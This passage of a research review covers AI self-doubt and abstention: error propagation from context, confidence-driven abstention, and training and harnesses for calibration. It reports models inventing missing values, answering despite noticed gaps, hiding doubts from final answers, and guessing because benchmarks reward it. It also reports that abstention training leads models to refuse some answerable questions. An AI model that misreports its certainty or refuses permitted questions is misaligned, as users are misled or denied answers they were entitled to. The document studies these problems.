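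A much shorter message might therefore work as well as the log, which adds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to every question. In one of its games, Llama was 83% confident on average and right 65% of the time. The researchers could have told it that it was overconfident by 18 points, or subtracted 18 points from its confidence in later answers. They ruled out numerical corrections because these require marked answers, but the game uses 50 marked answers too.

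A record can improve discrimination only if it contains something about the tasks themselves. The contracts experiment included the full tasks, but only a few. Retrieving similar marked cases is more targeted, but it helped one model and hurt another in tests by Xiao and colleagues.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Keeping more detail in the record is also risky. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

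The researchers then replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it followed correctly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward did not count as a new one. For example, if the context gave the last total as 57 and the next word was worth 12, then 69 was right.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Larger models handled long contexts better but were no less affected by errors in them. The researchers argue that past errors lead to new ones because a model learns to produce likely continuations of text, and an error-filled transcript is likely to continue with more errors.

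Even a small rise in the error rate matters in a long task. If each step is right with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 34 at 98%.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in published descriptions of agents' failures. They estimated that failures resembling it made up 20% of the total on a test of research questions, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks described in text. These figures are rough because they depend on the researchers' own reading of the descriptions, and an agent can repeat an action for reasons other than its earlier errors.

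Asking models to recheck the total at every turn did not solve the problem. It helped Google's Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on older information.

Repeating one wrong answer has an even stronger effect. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed models a conversation in which they seemed to have already answered the question wrongly and nobody had objected. Accuracy on a small set of spatial problems fell by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's initial reliability on a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would still solve that problem after seeing the wrong answer.

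The researchers also gave seven small open models graduate-level science questions with four options, and planted a random wrong option as the earlier answer. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers were the planted one, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The models' answers also became more consistent. For Qwen3-4B, the average entropy of 50 sampled answers fell from 0.78 bits to 0.15 after two repetitions and 0.02 after ten.

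An uncorrected mistake in the context can lead a model to give a wrong answer confidently. If a system then samples more answers in the same conversation to check for agreement, many of them will agree, but this will be very little evidence that they are correct. New samples should come from a context without the failed attempt.

Nam and colleagues reduced the damage by training small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The training helped the models keep their original ability when the context was misleading, but did not reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

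### Do reasoning and warning labels protect a model?

Reasoning seemed at first to solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected by past errors, even when every earlier total was wrong. The models did not refer back to those totals in their reasoning traces, so they may have worked out each turn almost independently. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to get the task right rather than just continue the text.

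Later work on newer models is less reassuring. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems accompanied by one or two wrong solutions written by strong open models. The prompt told the model to verify each solution before producing its own. The table combines results for 60 problems from four maths contests, chosen because the open models solved them only some of the time.

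| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 59.9% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 51.1% | 17.7% | 21.5% |

The two leading commercial models lost only a few points, and some of that could be chance because the test had only 60 problems. Most open models lost far more, and gpt-oss-20B lost about two-thirds of its accuracy after seeing one wrong solution. When gpt-oss-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas taking the majority of independent answers steadily improved it. Neither this study nor the others on past errors included the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, which may be even less affected.

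A failure record labels wrong answers as wrong, which most of these experiments did not do. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such labels help by telling open models that an earlier solution was incorrect and warning them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. When the models had themselves correctly concluded that the solution was wrong, two Nvidia models recovered most or all of their accuracy, and sometimes did better than with no earlier solution. But gpt-oss-20B remained much worse, so recognising an error evidently doesn't always stop it from influencing a model.

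The Game of 24 shows how this influence works. Any solution can be drawn as a tree that shows which numbers the model combines first and with which operation. The researchers compared trees by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. After reading a wrong solution, models produced trees closer to that solution's tree than the ones they produced without reading it. They were reusing parts of the failed approach while apparently trying to find a new one.

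Past errors did not hurt Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment, but Qwen3-32B lost 14 points on the contest problems, probably because it read a different kind of error. The running totals were short answers to earlier steps, which the model could ignore. Each contest problem came with a full wrong solution to that same problem, and the prompt told the model to examine it. The log in *REHEARSE* is more like the running totals because it contains only brief wrong answers to other questions, and adding it to step-by-step reasoning barely changed accuracy. The riskiest entry in a failure record is therefore probably a detailed wrong solution to the problem the model is about to solve. Cheng and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by training models to start afresh after rejecting an earlier solution, and also by rewriting or filtering the solution before the model read it.

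Adding accurate, relevant text to a model's context can improve one part of a task and harm another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time without reasoning. At each step, it had to write the number of records so far and flag any code it had seen before. Without added text, it never lost count in 20 runs. When a list of the codes already seen preceded each record, its error rate in spotting duplicates roughly halved, but it lost count in all 20 runs. It also lost count in every run when the added text was irrelevant.

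In a follow-up, Serval made one count in the model's history 10 too high. The model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. But a program supplied the true count, so the model never had to detect the error itself.

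## Do models act on their doubts?

Verification tests and failure records can give a model a reason to doubt an answer, but the doubt is useful only if it changes what the model does next. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child but leaves out the child's weight, which determines the dose. The model might note in its reasoning trace that the weight is missing, then assume 20 kilograms and give a dose anyway. It might also leave the assumption out of its answer. Having a doubt, acting on it and reporting it are separate steps, and a model can succeed at one and fail at the next.

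### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the first two steps separately. They gave two open reasoning models questions in maths, science, history and medicine that lacked a necessary piece of information. A separate model read each reasoning trace and judged whether it identified that information was missing.

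DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the gap in 45.3% of the questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. So both models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had noticed the gap. Failing to notice the gap was more common than noticing it and answering anyway. For the DeepSeek model, these happened in about 55% and 27% of all questions.

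*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) that models identified the missing information early, within roughly the first quarter of their traces. Some then made up a plausible value for the missing number and kept calculating.

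These tests use questions that have no answers. To see whether a model acts on doubts about its own answer, researchers need answerable questions.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

A model might abstain without using an estimate of its own chance of being right, because a question looks hard or is worded like questions that people often decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations from the use of confidence. They first asked models 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain, and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

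GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the difficulty or wording of the question, or the amount of relevant text a search could find. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By the threshold rule, a 77% threshold would suit a task in which a wrong answer loses more than three times what a right one gains.

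When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Per 100 questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt encouraged abstaining by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

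GPT-4o's token probabilities could have supported a much better choice of which questions to answer. On a separate set of similar questions, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure also held for the test questions, at least 81% of answers would have been right had GPT-4o answered only the 43% with the highest confidence. GPT-4o did answer 43% of the questions, but only 69.1% of those answers were right. Much of the loss therefore came from how GPT-4o acted on its uncertainty, which better detection alone would not have fixed.

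To test whether confidence actually causes abstention, the researchers changed it directly in the open model Gemma 3 27B.

1. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for each group and subtracted the second average from the first.
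3. On 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this difference to Gemma's hidden state, or subtracted it.

Without interference, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Adding the difference lowered this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%.

The experiment is a little less direct than it sounds, because the researchers chose the two groups by comparing Gemma's confidence in an answer with its confidence in abstaining. The difference between the groups therefore partly represents a preference for abstaining, and adding that difference was likely to have some effect. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect and a change in the decision rule for a quarter.

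The result also shows that confidence can be only loosely related to correctness. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered in its most hesitant state and 53.7% in its least hesitant, a small difference given how much its behaviour changed. The researchers found no sign that Gemma used any information about whether its answers were correct, beyond its confidence, when deciding whether to respond. A model that abstains based on confidence will still give wrong answers when it is confident in them.

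Finally, the researchers told the models what level of confidence to require. GPT-4o abstained more often as the required level rose, but it didn't apply the level as stated. When the instructions required only about 46% confidence, it still abstained half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. A developer who tells a model to answer only when it is 75% sure therefore can't assume that it will follow that threshold.

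### Why guessing pays

Models may also answer despite their doubts because tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge. On a 100-question test, each has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. The cautious model abstains on those 40, so on average it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The guessing model answers everything and averages 64 right and 36 wrong.

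| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of the cautious model | Score of the guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 64 |
| 1/3 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 48 | 28 |
| 3 | 36 | −44 |

With no penalty, the guessing model ranks higher despite making six times as many mistakes. A penalty of one-third of a point makes their scores equal.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still rank that response below a fair answer containing invented facts. They doubt that extra tests for invented facts will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule solved for the penalty. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper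 misprints this as 2). If the target is explicit, one model can be best at every level of caution, and benchmark designers don't have to agree on a single penalty. But GPT-4o followed stated thresholds only loosely, which suggests that models would need training to follow such targets.

The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring, but not that scoring is the main reason models guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on the kind of question used in training, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

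### Does reasoning training make models worse at abstaining?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of abstention. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which such training covers most.

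In 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same models. They also gave some of the questions to people, and every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the people did. But the people had an easier task, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a full reply. The models' prompt did include a warning that information might be missing.

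Other recent results are mixed. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how standard reasoning training affected abstention in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. Its measure, the F1 score, combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Training lowered F1 from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited the model to abstain, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt did not.

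Li and colleagues started from a model with no chatbot training, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even in their more favourable case, the trained model abstained on only 45.2% of the questions it should have declined. How much reasoning training harms abstention therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the prompt, but abstention remains poor in both cases.

### Training models to state their doubts

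Several groups have changed the training reward to encourage doubt. Their experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may differ in the leading commercial models.

Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence q along with each answer, and added a Brier score to the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

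If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. A hopeless answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Some other proper scoring rules can make the hopeless answer the better choice. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, honestly reported, would earn about −0.31 on average, which is less than the 0 for a hopeless answer.

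| Questions and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Training task, calibration included | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, calibration included | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

This is more than the uniform correction that turns Model A into Model B, because AUROC also improved. A separate classifier trained on the ordinary model's marked answers did almost as well on the training task, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other tests. The new reward trains a model to express uncertainty but not to abstain. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which answers are withheld, and with an AUROC below 0.7, a strict threshold would withhold many correct answers.

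Before the usual training, Li and colleagues instead added a stage in which the model learned to judge which of two reasoning traces for the same problem was more trustworthy. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised F1 for abstention by 5.6 points over the standard method and also raised maths accuracy by 2.2 points.

### Rewarding a safe alternative

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide whether to attempt a task or take a safe alternative, such as abstaining or undoing its changes. The model receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe alternative. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c.

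Standard reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. In a simple maze with an easy path to a safe square, a small network soon went to the safe square every time whenever c was 0.3 or more. Once a model nearly always takes the safe option, it has almost no successes to learn from, and the training signal that could change its behaviour fades. The researchers therefore trained models to maximise a different quantity:

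(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Because the first term is logarithmic, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% improves that term as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The model therefore keeps a strong incentive to try even when success is unlikely.

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems, using a line in each prompt to set the level of caution. On AIME, a difficult contest for school students, the model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming it answered nearly every problem at the boldest setting, it abstained on about 73 in 100 at the most cautious, and only about three of those abstentions replaced a right answer. About a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

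AIME understates how many successes caution usually sacrifices, because the model failed most of the problems anyway. But caution can also increase successes, as it did in the game Minesweeper, where the safe alternative was to avoid the mines without clearing the whole board. Rewarding this alternative at c = 0.5 raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. The model trained without this reward took more fatal risks late in the game, when a gamble was often its only remaining way to win.

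*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave models partial credit for answering "I don't know" to maths problems. It found that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss in performance, particularly in larger models.

### Making the model decide early

Gu and colleagues tried to make models abstain when they notice that a question is unanswerable, by moving the decision to the start of the trace. Their method makes the model first write a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", and stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for following its verdict and for reaching the right result, and penalises it for declining answerable questions.

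After this training, both models abstained in more than 99% of cases where they detected a gap. They also declined some answerable questions, which they had never done before. The DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of them and the Qwen model 5.3%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many questions are really unanswerable. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 questions, of which 50 lack necessary information. The prompt in the middle rows only told the model to check for missing information before answering.

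| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined, out of 50 | Answerable questions declined, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, prompt only | 26 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, trained | 44 | 72 |
| Qwen, original | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen, trained | 36 | 50 |

For Qwen, the prompt provides most of the benefit. Training catches three more bad questions but adds 39 needless refusals. For DeepSeek, training catches 18 more bad questions but adds 68 refusals, which might be justified in medicine but probably not in homework help.

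Tsvilodub and colleagues let the model begin reasoning as usual but reward it for stopping soon after it notices that something is missing:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (share of the trace written after noticing)

A justified abstention counts as correct. Suppose a model notices the gap as it writes its tenth sentence. It scores 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, 0.63 if it abstains after 40, and 0.13 if it makes up an answer after 40.

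Across four models, this reward raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 17.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives the improvement as 14.7%. Traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, which can include needless abstentions as well as wrong answers. A simple length penalty shortened the traces even more but reduced accuracy by 9 points. Training that rewarded only the right outcome reduced accuracy by just 2 points and also improved abstention, so the extra reward term may mainly save computation.

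### Stopping partway through

Some attempts look promising at first and go wrong later. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave the model unchanged and add a small probe that reads its hidden state after every token. They trained the probe on complete attempts at maths problems, with every point in each attempt labelled by whether the final answer was right. The probe learned to estimate the attempt's chance of success at any point. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the system stops the attempt and abstains.

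Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 43% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of contest questions. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 91% of its remaining answers were right. The best method that decided at a fixed point in the trace reached 75%. But out of every 100 problems, the system answered only 10 and got about 9 right, so it withheld about 34 of the 43 right answers the model would have given.

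Milder settings also lose correct answers. On school maths, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised the same model's accuracy on those it answered from 88% to 92%, but it would have solved about half of the problems it skipped.

The researchers set the threshold by choosing how often the system should abstain, so only the order of the probe's estimates mattered, and any gain came from discrimination. A probe trained on school maths worked almost as well on the contest problems. This is encouraging, but both tests were in maths.

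### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Abstaining is less of a loss if someone else can take over. The length of the reasoning trace is a simple way to choose which cases to hand over, because failing attempts tend to be longer. Researchers reported in 2025 that Qwen3 235B-A22B got about 3% of a set of difficult maths problems wrong. Using trace length to pick 7.5% of the problems for a human expert cut the error rate to less than 1%.

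For every 1,000 problems, the expert would receive 75, including more than 20 of the 30 that the model would have got wrong. The model could have solved the other 45 to 55, so the expert would do a lot of unnecessary work for each error caught, but far less than if they checked all 1,000. Up to ten errors with unremarkable traces would still get through. The calculation assumes that the expert always gets the right answer.

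Waiting for a long trace before asking for help also wastes time. In the same experiments, the researchers put a faster model without long reasoning in front of DeepSeek R1 and let it send difficult questions straight to the expert. This cut delays by around 40% and costs by about half.

Davidov and colleagues warn that successful abstention may lead users to assume that a model always abstains when it is uncertain, and so to check its remaining answers less carefully.

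### Reporting a failure

When a model does answer, or finishes a longer task, the user often relies on the model's own account of how the work went. In one example from Arora and colleagues, a model trained only to produce right answers wrote "This is speculative" in its trace shortly before settling on a guess, but its final answer did not include that warning.

OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions tries to let a model report its faults without penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. The models often reported faults that their main answers had concealed. But a confession can include only faults the model has detected, so it is likely to omit confident errors.

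A longer task gives the user more to check. Arora and colleagues point out that someone has to review an agent's code and confirm what the agent did, and that this work is tedious and error-prone.

A failure record based on the model's own reports would leave out failures the model detected but didn't report, as well as those it never detected.

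## Can failure records and tests be combined in one system?

An ordinary program can keep the record of failures, run the tests and decide whether an answer reaches the user, so the system doesn't have to rely on the model to report its failures or act on its doubts. Several existing systems do part of this. Depending on the system, past results determine whether the model may answer, whether it tries again, whether it checks a step, or what advice it reads before it starts.

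### Taking the decision away from the model

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured what a program can achieve by overruling the model. Wang first tested 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding, to find where each was weak. An area counted as weak if the model's accuracy fell below its own median. The models then worked on two-part tasks, with each part from a different area. They could usually answer a part themselves, use a tool or hand it over.

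The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak areas that a model attempted alone and got wrong. Despite its name, the rate doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

| Level of control | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model saw only the task | 0.600 |
| The model also saw its own scores in each area | 0.605 |
| The model saw its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
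| A program used the scores to hand over parts in weak areas | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, and telling them to use the scores helped only a little. Outside control cut the rate by 76%, but much of that drop is guaranteed by the measure, which counts failures only in weak areas. The program was meant to stop the models from attempting those areas. Wang also reports that this control beat handing over the least confident answers, but that comparison has the same flaw, because the measure leaves out errors the confidence method catches elsewhere.

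For 11 of the models, we can use Wang's figures to check something more informative, whether the answers the models still gave were better.

| Out of 100 parts | Model answers and is right | Model answers and is wrong | Someone or something else takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 32.4 | 57.4 | 10.2 |
| Outside control | 21.0 | 24.7 | 54.3 |

The share of the models' answers that were right rose from 36% to 46%. If the program had handed over the same number of parts at random, the models would have kept about 16.5 right answers instead of 21. So a record with only eight categories modestly improves discrimination.

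In return, the models handled only 45.7% of the parts themselves, down from 89.8% without outside control. In 38.7% of the hand-overs, the model had not failed when it worked without control. Overall success rose from 42.6% to 75.3%, assuming that whoever takes over is always right. But in a separate sample of 540 parts, the people and tools that took over were right only 50.2% of the time. At that level of accuracy, outside control raised overall success from 37% to 47%.

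### Deciding when to try again

A program can have the model retry a doubtful task instead of handing it over. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a "metacognitive harness", a program that uses the model's stated confidence to control its attempts.

1. Before solving a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to know how to solve it. The prompt forbids any working out.
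2. The model solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A decision rule turns the two ratings into a choice between stopping and trying again. The researchers fitted this rule to the model's results on 100 marked problems.
4. A new attempt sees the earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but none of the earlier reasoning.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model reads their reasoning and picks one answer. It doesn't see the ratings.

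The researchers tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, programming and reasoning about images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Review and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then combine them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The improvement came from problems where the model had low or medium confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% at low confidence and from 36% to 55% at medium confidence. At high confidence, it went from 67% to 64%. A third of the high-confidence first answers were wrong, but the harness rarely rechecked them because of that confidence.

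The 100 marked problems are a small failure record, but the rule uses only the two ratings and the outcome. Fitting the rule can show that a rating of 0.8 from this model usually means a right answer, but not that the same rating is much less reliable in organic chemistry than in algebra.

It is also unclear how much the rule itself contributes. On a subset of 100 questions, the harness scored 47.0%, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. With so few questions, the harness's true accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. When new attempts could read the earlier reasoning in full, the score fell to 40.0%. That drop is also within the margin of error, though it is consistent with the evidence that a wrong solution in the context makes a model more likely to repeat the mistake.

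The ratings didn't help choose among several answers to the same problem because they barely varied between attempts. Their typical spread was 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether nine models' ratings were good enough to control a harness, and only Sonnet 4.6 met all six of their targets. These may have been the wrong targets. Gemini 3 Flash failed because its raw ratings were badly calibrated, but its two ratings combined had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.757 for Sonnet. Fitting a rule to the marked problems lowered Gemini's calibration error to 0.149, which met the target. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC, so Gemini might have been the better candidate.

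### Deciding when to check

A record can also show which checks are worth making. *Self-Verification Dilemma* begins by measuring how often four reasoning models comment on their own reasoning. These comments often made up around a third of the steps in a trace. In Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of them rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. The models also made more of these comments on a set of easier maths problems than on difficult contest problems, so the checks weren't concentrated where errors were likely.

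The researchers used past rechecks to skip some of the new ones.

1. They collected 10,000 rechecks from the model's earlier work and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary, if it corrected an error, or unnecessary, if it changed nothing.
2. As the model reasons, a small classifier detects any sentence that begins a recheck.
3. The system finds the 30 past rechecks whose surrounding text is most similar.
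4. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to move on. Otherwise the recheck continues.

The abstract says this saves up to 20.3% of the text, but the results show that figure came from skipping every recheck the classifier detected. When the record was used to decide which rechecks to skip, the largest saving was 16.8%. The results are averages over five sets of maths problems.

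| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all rechecks skipped | Accuracy, record decides | Text saved, all skipped | Text saved, record decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

Using the record kept at least 70% of the saving in text and avoided most or all of the accuracy loss. This suggests that the record can distinguish useful rechecks from useless ones, although the main comparison doesn't include skipping the same number of rechecks at random. If accuracy fell in proportion to the text saved, random skipping would have lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about one point.

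The labels limit what such a record can do. A recheck that approves a wrong result changes nothing, just like one that confirms a correct result, so GPT-5 could easily have labelled it unnecessary. The system would then learn to skip checks on the kinds of step where the model fails to detect its own mistakes. It would be better to replace the model's recheck on those steps with an outside test.

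### Memories that store lessons

Many agents keep written advice instead of counts. An early system, *Reflexion* (2023), has an agent turn feedback on an attempt into a short written reflection and read it before the next attempt. This raised success by 22 percentage points on text-based household tasks, 20 on reasoning questions and up to 11 on Python programming. But *Reflexion* uses the true outcome to decide which attempts to retry, as Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) point out in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*. Its gains therefore have the same weakness as the early self-correction results that relied on an answer key.

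*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons meant to carry over to different tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. It then writes strategies from successes and warnings from failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. For a new task, the agent retrieves lessons from the most similar past tasks.

On a large set of web browsing tasks, this raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 points. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures too, so the lessons from failures added about three of the eleven points gained.

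A written lesson can also outlast the evidence for it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong lesson leads an agent to act wrongly, and how the record of that action is then used to write new lessons, so the mistake can return even after someone deletes the original lesson. The paper's system keeps the raw attempts and outcomes, writes fresh advice for each task where that seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards. The table shows its results averaged over three sets of tasks and three open models.

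| What the agent could draw on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and past attempts | 49.3% |
| Past attempts | 53.5% |
| Past attempts, with fresh advice | 59.9% |

Agents that had only past attempts did better than agents that also had stored lessons. Some of the advantage in the last row may come from another feature of the system, which uses outcomes on similar tasks to decide whether to write advice and what kind to write.

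These studies measure how often agents succeed and how much work they do, but not whether the agents get better at knowing when they will fail. An agent that succeeds more often but remains 90% sure of everything still gives no warning of any particular failure. Memory may even make the agents' confidence less accurate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey which found that agents' stated confidence becomes more inflated and less reliable as the memory in their context grows.

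Li and colleagues come closest to joining a record of failures to a test.

1. A model answers a set of training questions several times each. The questions it always gets wrong enter the record as errors.
2. A stronger model explains each error, corrects the reasoning and states a general principle. The researchers remove corrections that are themselves wrong.
3. On a new question, the original model writes an answer, retrieves similar entries and compares its answer with them to judge whether it is right. A separate measure of uncertainty flags some of the answers it approves.
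4. If the answer fails, the model starts again with the retrieved entries in view but without the rejected answer.

Reading the entries before answering raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 61.2% to 66.0%. With entries containing only correct solutions, its accuracy was 65.0%, so including errors added one point. For Llama-3.1-8B, including errors added 2.3 points. Explanations seem to matter, because showing GPT-3.5 a fixed set of paired right and wrong solutions without explanations lowered its accuracy to 57.0%.

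GPT-3.5 reached 76.9% when the true answers were used to decide which responses to redo. This score measures how well the record helps the model repair known errors, not whether comparing an answer with past errors helps it detect a new one.

### Putting a number on one answer

In the simplest combined system, a program uses Bayes' rule to combine the success rate in the record with a test result, and the model has no part in the decision.

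The earlier test passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses nine points for every point a right answer gains, the threshold for answering is a 90% chance of being right.

| Success rate in the record | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 9% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% |

When both answers pass the same test, the system answers the task with the 90% record and abstains on the one with the 60% record. In 1,000 tasks of the harder kind, 570 right answers and 80 wrong ones would pass. Releasing them would score 570 − 9 × 80 = −150, so abstaining is better, even though it withholds the 570 right answers.

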